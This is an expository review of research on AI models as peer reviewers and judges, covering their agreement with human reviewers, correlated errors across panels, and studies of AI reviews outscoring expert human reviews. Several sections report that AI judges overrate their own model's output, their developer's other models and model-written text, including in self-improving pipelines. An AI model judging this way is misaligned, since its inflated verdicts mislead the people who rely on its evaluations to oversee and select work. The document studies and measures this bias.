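How closely an AI judge's ranking of papers matches people's depends heavily on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the form the original reviewers saw. People gave the papers an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, gave them 7.9. Although GPT-5 gave higher scores than people did, it ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and the average human scores. The correlations for Llama and Qwen were −0.01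 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero.

The 0.62 is far higher than the correlations between human reviewers in the previous section partly because an average of several reviews is less noisy than a single review and so easier to match. Across all ICLR 2026 papers, two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.18. At that level of noise, a correlation of 0.62 with the average of 3.8 reviews corresponds to about 0.39 with a single reviewer. GPT-5's result is still higher than the 0.18 between humans, but with a sample of only 50 papers, luck could have played a large part.

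Two larger comparisons suggest that strong models now rank papers about as well as a typical human reviewer. Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and found that individual models agreed with human reviewers as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. Guo asked three models to estimate how each of roughly 100 submissions ranked among all the papers at the conference. The models' estimates correlated with two human reviewers' judgments more strongly than a third reviewer's did, by 0.17 to 0.21, but the confidence intervals extended from −0.04 to 0.42. Matching a human reviewer is a low standard, since one reviewer's score predicts another's poorly.

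Some of the agreement in such studies may come from models remembering the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author of each of 27 decided ICLR 2026 papers from the title alone. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognized, though Guo expected it to accept about five. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tried to avoid the problem by choosing models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted. Guo also tested models on papers that had no decision yet.

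Instructions can bring a lenient judge's scores closer to human scores. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tested ten versions of the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2. The version that told the model to score lower and gave it historical scores came closest to the average human score, but it also weakened agreement with human rankings. A conference that wants stricter decisions may do better to leave the scores alone and raise the acceptance threshold, as in the GPT-4o-mini test.

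### Agreement on what is wrong with a paper

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, the models complained more often than people about missing comparisons with existing methods and less often about computing costs. Fichtl and colleagues split reviews into separate concerns and counted how many of the weaknesses people raised were also in each model's reviews. GPT-5 raised 46% of the weaknesses they classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

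GPT-5 covered 52% of these weaknesses, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of the weaknesses raised by the other reviewers. But GPT-5 also raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses that a typical person raises, GPT-5 and human reviewers covered about the same share.

A person's criticism may be wrong or trivial, so an AI judge that misses it isn't necessarily at fault. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they constructed. The earlier results they discuss are mixed. At the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did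 on 119 articles. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. If AI reviews are often better than human ones, agreement with people understates how good AI judges are.

### Agreement between models

AI judges differ widely in how severe they are. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 articles already published in journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), models' average ICLR ratings for the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

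Despite these differences, the models' reviews are more alike than human reviews are. Baumann and colleagues used an OpenAI model to convert each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and language, and measured the similarity of two reviews by the angle between their embeddings. This method produced the earlier figures of 0.811 for human reviews of the same paper and 0.882 for AI reviews. The AI figure compares a review by GPT-5.1 with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the similarity extends across companies. When the team used only the sections on weaknesses and questions, the human figure fell to 0.658 and the AI figure only to 0.835.

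AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for humans. Part of the reason is stock phrasing. For example, Claude asked some form of "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers.

Part of this similarity arises because both models in the experiment followed the same detailed instructions. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which compares the claims in reviews as well as the wording, shows that a shared form can make human reviews more similar too. ICLR's 2023 form had a separate field for every reviewer to discuss clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and the overlap between reviews rose that year.

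The difference was much smaller in the real reviews that Baumann and colleagues examined. Of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, detection software had flagged 15,899 as fully AI-generated. The average similarity across papers was 0.486 for the flagged reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The flagged reviews were longer, and among reviews of similar length the averages were closer, at 0.480 and 0.471. Reviewers who used AI presumably chose different models and prompts, which may have preserved some variety.

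The pattern was stronger in the scores from the 60-paper experiment, where GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49 with each other but AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. Human reviewers of the same papers correlated at just 0.14 with one another, so the low correlation between AI and human scores is not evidence that the models judged badly. The 0.15 also pools two models with different average scores, which lowers the correlation. Separately, GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.26 with human reviewers and Claude at 0.12.

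### Predicting which papers get in

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well average scores predicted ICLR's final decisions. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI-written review, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

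Human and AI scores both influenced which papers were accepted, because people had submitted the AI-written reviews to the conference. The number of reviews matters more, since papers received about four each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-written, so the human average usually included more scores. Among 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, human scores still predicted the decisions better, with an AUC of 0.798 compared with 0.751 for AI scores, but the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047.

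Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's results allow a similar comparison with models that had no influence on the decisions. Their published test statistics don't fit the stated sample of 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but do fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected. Assuming the smaller sample, the AUC was about 0.75 for Claude, 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score. The human score has the same advantages as before, so the gap is weak evidence about who judged the papers better.

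### Why a large panel can be worth two judges

Organizers often respond to an unreliable reviewer by adding more reviewers, but a larger panel can't average out a shared bias. A short calculation shows how much the panel still gains. Suppose there are n judges, each judge's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

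[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. If r is 0.5, the average of three judges has an error variance of 0.67s², compared with 0.33s² for three independent judges. With a hundred judges it is 0.505s², and it never falls below 0.5s², the variance for two independent judges, however large the panel. The table shows the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

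| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 1/3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Leniency doesn't affect this calculation if a judge applies it equally to every paper, because adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors matter when they favour some papers over others, as a preference for a particular style does. The same limit applies to the juries of AI judges that some developers use in training.

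Real panels come close to these figures. Mueller and colleagues found that a panel of eight AI reviewers from different model families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. If a single model is about as accurate as a single person, these results imply an r of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the models. At the upper end of that range, most of the benefit of a panel comes from the second and third judges.

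Even combined, the comments from the panel's eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that this measure gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The result shows that the panel can't fully replace human reviewers, but not that its reviews are less useful overall.

### Shared insight or shared error

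The formula above concerns only errors, so the 0.49 correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude is not a valid value for r. Some of that agreement may come from both models correctly rating good work highly.

Human scores help a little in separating shared insight from shared error. Suppose that models and people have only one thing in common, a single view of what makes a paper good. The correlation between any two reviewers is then the product of their separate correlations with that view. From the figures for the 60 papers, GPT-5.1 and Claude should correlate at (0.26 × 0.12) / 0.14, or about 0.22. The actual correlation is 0.49, more than twice as high, which suggests that the models share something with each other that they don't share with people. The estimate is rough because there are so few papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 alone runs from about 0.27 to 0.66.

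Baumann and colleagues think shared training biases are the more likely explanation, which is plausible, but the scores can't prove it. Both models might instead have detected real faults that busy human reviewers missed, such as a claim in the abstract that a table in the appendix contradicts.

Settling the question requires papers whose right answer is known independently of any reviewer. One method is to insert errors deliberately and see which judges find them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with astrophysics papers and six AI reviewing systems. The correlations between the systems' records of hits and misses ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two systems that used the same structured prompt had one of the higher correlations, 0.48, even though one read the paper in a single pass and the other worked in steps with tools.

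Suppose a panel has two systems that each find half of the errors. If they worked independently, both would miss 25% of the errors. With a correlation of 0.2, both would miss 30%, and with 0.54, both would miss 38.5%. A second system therefore helps, but less than its detection rate suggests. Some of the overlap occurs because some errors are harder to find than others. The choice of model also matters, as detection rates in Hamroun's test with planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

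Planted errors can't show whether judges share a mistaken idea of which research is important. To find that out, researchers would need judgments from many independent experts on the same papers, or later evidence such as whether others could replicate the findings. They would also need to record false alarms, because two judges that object to the same sound argument share an error too.

Outside peer review, researchers can measure shared errors directly by using tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. Models with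 the same developer or design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) also reported that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, using better models as judges on a panel will make each judge more accurate but reduce the benefit of having several.

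Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, concludes that models fail together mostly because some questions are hard, and that high agreement alone doesn't reveal a hidden monoculture. Across 27,842 test questions, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

However, adjusting for difficulty also removes some of the information a panel's organizer needs. These statistical models estimate a question's difficulty from the language models' own answers. If every language model shares the same misconception, the question looks difficult, and the shared error disappears from the remaining correlation. A paper that every judge on a panel misjudges will get the wrong verdict, whether it was hard to assess or the judges share a prejudice. The cause still matters for choosing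 a remedy, because human reviewers would also struggle with a hard paper but might not share the prejudice.

### When AI reviewers read each other's reviews

In the experiments described so far, models judged separately. But in many pipelines, later judges see what earlier ones wrote, as reviewers and area chairs do at a conference. Mueller and colleagues followed AI reviewers through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision. According to Newsroom America, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but not closer to human ratings. Similarly, discussion in human grant panels produces agreement within a panel but not between panels.

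In the last stage, nine models acted as area chairs and decided which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the original human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conference had based its decision on them. Even so, agreement among all nine models is not a reliable sign that a decision is right when they have all read the same reviews.

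Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that discouraged conformity, and pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

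## When a judge favours its own model's output

Most of the judges in the previous section graded papers written by people. In a closed pipeline, models also write the work, and the judge may be a copy of the model that wrote it. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own model's output higher than the output deserves. A judge with this tendency gives its own model's habits an advantage in every round of selection.

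Three other patterns look much like a judge favouring its own output. A strong model may be right to choose its own answers because they are better than its rivals'. A judge may favour its whole family, meaning models from the same developer and series, or model-written text in general over text by people.

### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a judge compares a person's answers to 100 questions separately with its own answers, a related model's and an unrelated model's. The related and unrelated models each really beat the person on 50 questions. The table shows how often the judge would pick each model's answers in four situations.

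| Situation | Own answers really better | Picks own | Picks related model's | Picks unrelated model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers are better | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Self-preference | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Preference for its family | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Preference for model-written text | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The judge picks its own answers 70% of the time in every row. To tell real merit from self-preference, a researcher needs some way of knowing which answers are better. Telling self-preference from the two broader preferences also requires comparisons that leave out the judge's own answers.

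The remedy depends on which outputs the judge favours. If it favours only its own, any other model can replace it. If it also favours output from its developer's other models, the replacement should come from a different developer. If models favour model-written text in general, changing the judge does not help, and the pipeline needs people or an outside check.

### The 2024 finding and a stricter test

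Panickssery and colleagues (2024) made self-preference widely known. They had models compare summaries of news articles and found that the better a model could recognize its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. This suggested that a judge favours its own work because it recognizes it. But early tests like this one did not fully separate self-preference from real differences in quality, so later researchers turned to mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where they could check the answers.

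When the correct answers are known, the bias is the share of questions on which the judge picks its own answer minus the share on which its answer is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better on 50 of 100 questions, and the judge picks its own answer on 45 of those 50 and on 20 of the other 50. It then picks itself 65% of the time, which is 15 percentage points too high. This difference comes from the 20 questions it wrongly awarded to itself, minus the 5 it wrongly awarded to the other model.

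Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this measure overstates self-preference. The undeserved wins come from questions the judge got wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem often struggles to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guessed, it would pick its own wrong answer half the time, even with no preference for its own answers.

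The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge in the example picks the other model's wrong answers 18 times, only 2 of its own 20 undeserved wins can be put down to the judge favouring its own output.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The team found only limited evidence that asking a judge to reason step by step reduces the bias.

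The 89.6% is an average over mostly small or old models, and it may not apply to the strongest current ones. Among the Qwen2.5 judges tested on open-ended requests, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, picked its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and the control removed the whole effect. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, did so only 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 points remained after the control, so more of its mistakes favoured itself. Some of those 11.9 points could come from errors in the answer key, which for these requests was a majority vote of three other models.

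The control can also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a model related to the judge, subtracting the judge's preference for that answer also subtracts any preference for its own model family.

### Equal answers and checkable rubrics

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an answer key by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 points. The paper then measures how often a judge picks its own answer from such a pair and subtracts a baseline, which is calculated from comparisons that include none of the judge's own answers. The baseline is meant to remove the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style.

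Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not favour their own output any less, and sometimes favoured it more. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The method's weak point is how it defines equal quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counts as a tie. Averaging the two scores helps, and human experts grouped 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs the same way the method did. But if GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue some feature of an answer, a judge that values it correctly will look biased.

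Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference persisted even when the rubric consisted of requirements that a program can verify. A limit of 200 words would be one example, since software can count the words and show whether the judge was wrong. The finding is important because a wrong verdict on such a requirement can't be defended as a different view of quality.

### Eight models judge medical answers

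The most detailed recent measurements come from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen series. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical information platform, and then ranked all eight answers to every question. The judges saw the answers in random order, without model names, and scored them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking them.

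The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Writing good answers does not raise a model's bias score, because every judge ranks the same text.

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges showed this bias.

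| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Win rate for its own answers, as judge | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
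| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

Both Qwen models ranked their own weak answers somewhat higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers near the top, but so did the other judges. Win rates would have made Opus look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look only modestly biased.

The two ends of the list also limit rank bias. For example, an answer can't rise above first place. Opus's win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04, while the other judges gave them about 2.0, so its bias of 0.97 is nearly the largest it could have had. We can't conclude from this figure that Opus is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had more room to rise.

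Careless judging can look like self-preference when the judge's own answers are weak. Random errors pull an answer's rank toward the middle, so a careless judge would rank Qwen's weak answers too high even without favouring any model. The same errors would push Opus's and Terra's strong answers down, so they can't explain why those two judges favour their own.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed a blinded review by physicians, so it is unclear whether a judge or the other seven were closer to the truth about a given answer. But the judges overrated their own answers by about one place on average. The true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, whatever their order, while the ranks that the judges gave their own answers average about 3.4.

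### Loyalty to the family

Ansari and colleagues grouped the two models from each developer into a family and found that judges ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it can't separate self-preference from family preference.

The two averages together do allow a rough estimate. Let x be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, compared with the ranks from other families, and y the advantage it gives its relative's. The family figure is the average of the two:

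(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

In the earlier measure, one of the seven other judges is the relative, so the comparison understates x by a seventh of y:

x − y/7 = 1.22

Solving these equations gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. On this estimate, most of the apparent self-preference is a preference that related models share, so replacing the judge with another model from the same developer would remove little of it. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families.

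Using a panel of judges from different model families works better against this bias than against errors that models from all developers share. If each family favours its own output, the biases partly cancel out across the panel. When a single model generates all the output being judged, this happens only if most of the judges come from other families.

### What happens when the judge knows the author

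A common precaution is to hide the author's name from the judge. In the medical study, this made little difference. When Ansari and colleagues named the author of every answer on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the five scoring criteria on another sample also left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as their style, choice of evidence or medical opinions.

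Opinions shared by the judge and the generator deserve more attention than they usually get. A model that ranks a certain drug as the best first treatment will recommend it, and will mark that recommendation as correct when acting as a judge. The judge doesn't need to recognise the output as its own for this to happen. This still harms a pipeline, because a judge that shares the generator's mistake will approve it.

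In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 it thought would make the best basis for a story. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

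When the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. Most of that gap came from real differences between the selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The team then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary by judge.

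In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Compared with no label, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

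This seems to contradict the medical study, in which revealing authorship slightly reduced the bias, but the two experiments gave the judges different information. Ansari and colleagues showed eight real names side by side, and a name such as GPT-5.6 Terra helps a judge favour itself only if it can identify that name as its own. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised the scores of blog posts and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging.

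A self-improving agent often gives its judge the more dangerous kind of label, because a prompt such as "review your draft" identifies the draft as the judge's own work. Deleting that phrase has no downside, but it won't remove the preference that the medical judges showed even when they saw no names.

### Preference for model-written text

One explanation for self-preference is that AI judges favour familiar text. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did. If familiarity does raise scores, a judge should also favour writing from related models, and from unrelated models trained on similar text.

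Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested the wider preference by having models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of consumer products, academic papers and films. The models favoured the model-written descriptions more strongly than people who faced the same kind of choice. The human comparison is needed because a model may simply write better descriptions. It shows that the models were not just predicting what human readers would like, although people's taste is no more an objective measure of quality than the models' is.

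Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges could prefer model-written clinical answers to answers by people. According to Ansari and colleagues, the preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but in one experiment some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. In the eight-judge study, an answer twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places higher on average.

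### An AI judge compares human and AI reviews

King and Worthington compared human and AI reviews and found the AI reviews better on every measure. Their result is the hardest case to interpret. The judge and the AI reviewer came from different developers, so a preference for its own model's output can't explain the result, but a preference for model-written text in general could.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid and must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper in two setups. In one, Claude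 had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human review of each paper with the AI review. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the version with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and that the result of the other two depended on the order. GPT-5.5 made these comparisons without the papers. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review still won at least 132 times when King and Worthington later supplied the papers.

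Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know a model had written one review in each pair. Treating the 30 judgments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%, so the editors' preference is clear despite the small sample.

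*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, highlights that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the AI judge than it sounds, because a judge that chose the AI review every time without reading anything would also have matched the editors in 26 of 30 cases (87%).

### Rewriting the human reviews

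King and Worthington expected the objection that GPT-5.5 might simply favour the way models write. To test this, they had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style without changing the arguments, then had GPT-5.5 judge the pairs again. If style had decided the original comparisons, the rewritten reviews should have narrowed the gap.

None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, 新智元 reports. Claude's reviews averaged 8.7. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were similar in length. In another test, Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, and AI reviews won more than 90% of the comparisons with either judge.

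The rewriting is good evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the result, but it leaves the choice of points unchanged. Claude may raise the same kinds of objection as GPT-5.5 would, and GPT-5.5 may rate a review highly for making them. The ten models in Chae and colleagues' experiment had recognizable habits even when they only picked items from a list. They did not favour their own picks, so shared habits don't necessarily lead to bias, but changing the style can't rule it out. Swapping Claude and GPT as judges can't rule it out either, because both could have the same preferences.

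The scoring also rewarded breadth. GPT-5.5 rated reviews in up to seven areas, including methods, sources, and figures and tables. Human reviews averaged 2.95 out of 10 for figures and tables because many never mentioned them. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, so the standard was fair for this service, but an editor who wants to know whether the central argument holds might not care about breadth. Web search also made a difference. Claude won 62% of the comparisons on sources without it and all of them with it.

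The strongest evidence in Claude's favour comes from a fact check by King and Worthington. They had a model compare individual statements in the reviews with the papers and count a statement as wrong only if the paper contradicted it, as when a reviewer complains that a test is missing but it is in section 5. The checker marked 152 of the 956 statements it checked in the human reviews as wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 in the reviews by the version of Claude without tools (5.5%). The checker was itself a model, but people rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, it had been mistaken in marking Claude's statement as wrong. It also caught all 258 false statements the researchers had planted.

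### Heng Li's objections

Li (2026), a computational biologist, disputes the conclusion in *Is AI review better than human review?*. Li objects that AI judges assess reviews in similar ways, and that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge a review's depth. Li also argues that AI reviews look worse when authors and reviewers judge them, and that nobody has tested them in a normal review cycle, where authors must answer every comment.

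The worry about AI judges is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the three editors' choices or the low error rate. Shared taste could explain the whole result only if the editors had that taste too. They might, since people also like fluent, thorough text, and nobody rewrote the reviews before the editors read them.

Li's point about the editors is stronger. Someone who hasn't read the paper can judge whether a review is clear, specific and constructive, but not whether it has found the paper's real weakness. The fact check doesn't test for this either, because a review can be entirely accurate and still focus on trivial matters. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays a related complaint that the editors probably weren't specialists in the papers' subjects, and adds that the sample contained little qualitative research.

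The evidence from authors is more mixed than Li's answer of "generally no" suggests. In a journal study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), which Li cites, authors rated human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones. But authors surveyed there preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, though they listed weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI reviews' main faults. Li acknowledges that authors are not neutral judges of reviews, since they may prefer whichever one asks for less work.

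The objection about normal review cycles concerns a different use of AI reviews. Journal authors have to answer bad suggestions that rapidPeer authors can ignore, and Li describes an AI review with more than 30 points. Breadth that scores well as advice could therefore become a burden in journal review. King and Worthington make no claim about editorial decisions and did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. To narrow the dispute, they could ask the rapidPeer authors, who know their papers better than any editor, to compare the two reviews without knowing which was which. Specialists could then grade the revised papers.

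## Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

A judge that prefers AI-written reviews may also prefer AI-written papers. If so, a conference that relies on AI reviewers would accept some weak papers because models wrote them, and people who write their own papers would be at a disadvantage.

Two studies seem to disagree on whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 reviews from real conferences and concluded that AI-assisted reviewers give AI-assisted papers no special treatment. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, simulated a conference and found that AI reviewers scored AI-authored papers higher than human-authored papers on the same topics.

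### An apparent favour in conference reviews

Sharma and colleagues gathered public papers and reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS for 2024 and 2025, and from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, for 2025. Their main analysis uses ICLR because it publishes its rejected papers, whereas the public data from NeurIPS and ICML include almost no rejected papers. They called a text AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of it. By this standard, 3.3% of the papers and 26.7% of the reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. A person still submitted each rating, and people may have done all the research behind an AI-assisted paper.

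The average ICLR ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers were kinder to both kinds of paper, but 0.38 points kinder to AI-assisted ones. Some subject areas might have more AI use and also higher ratings, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts for subject area:

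rating = b₀ + b₁P + b₂R + b₃(P × R) + subject area

P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 for a human-written one, and R is coded the same way for reviews. The coefficient b₂ is the extra score that AI-assisted reviewers give human-written papers, and b₃ is the further amount they add for AI-assisted papers. The estimate of b₃ was 0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532), so subject area explained almost none of the gap.

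The regression still compares different papers, which may differ in quality. A stricter test compares ratings of the same paper, using the 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. For AI-assisted papers, ratings were 0.340 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews. For human-written papers, they were 0.244 points higher. The difference between these two gaps is 0.096 points, about a quarter of the regression estimate, with a p-value of 0.058 on a one-sided test.

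### Leniency towards weak papers

Sharma and colleagues explain the pattern without favouritism. In their account, AI-assisted reviews are more generous to weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. They set aside one human review of each paper at random and used its rating as a rough measure of quality. Among papers rated 3 or lower, the remaining AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than the remaining human ones. For better papers, the gap almost disappeared. Of the 333 AI-assisted papers in this comparison, 173 (52%) were in the lowest group, compared with 27.5% of the human-written papers.

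From these figures alone, we would expect AI-assisted reviewers to appear to favour AI-assisted papers. Suppose they add 0.45 points to every weak paper, whoever wrote it, and nothing to the rest. AI-assisted papers would then gain 0.23 points on average (0.52 × 0.45) and human-written papers 0.12 (0.275 × 0.45). The difference of 0.11 is close to the 0.096 that the team observed. If AI-assisted reviewers are also slightly generous to better papers, as the average gain of 0.244 suggests, the predicted difference falls to about 0.07.

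Within each quality group, the same-paper comparison found no significant favour:

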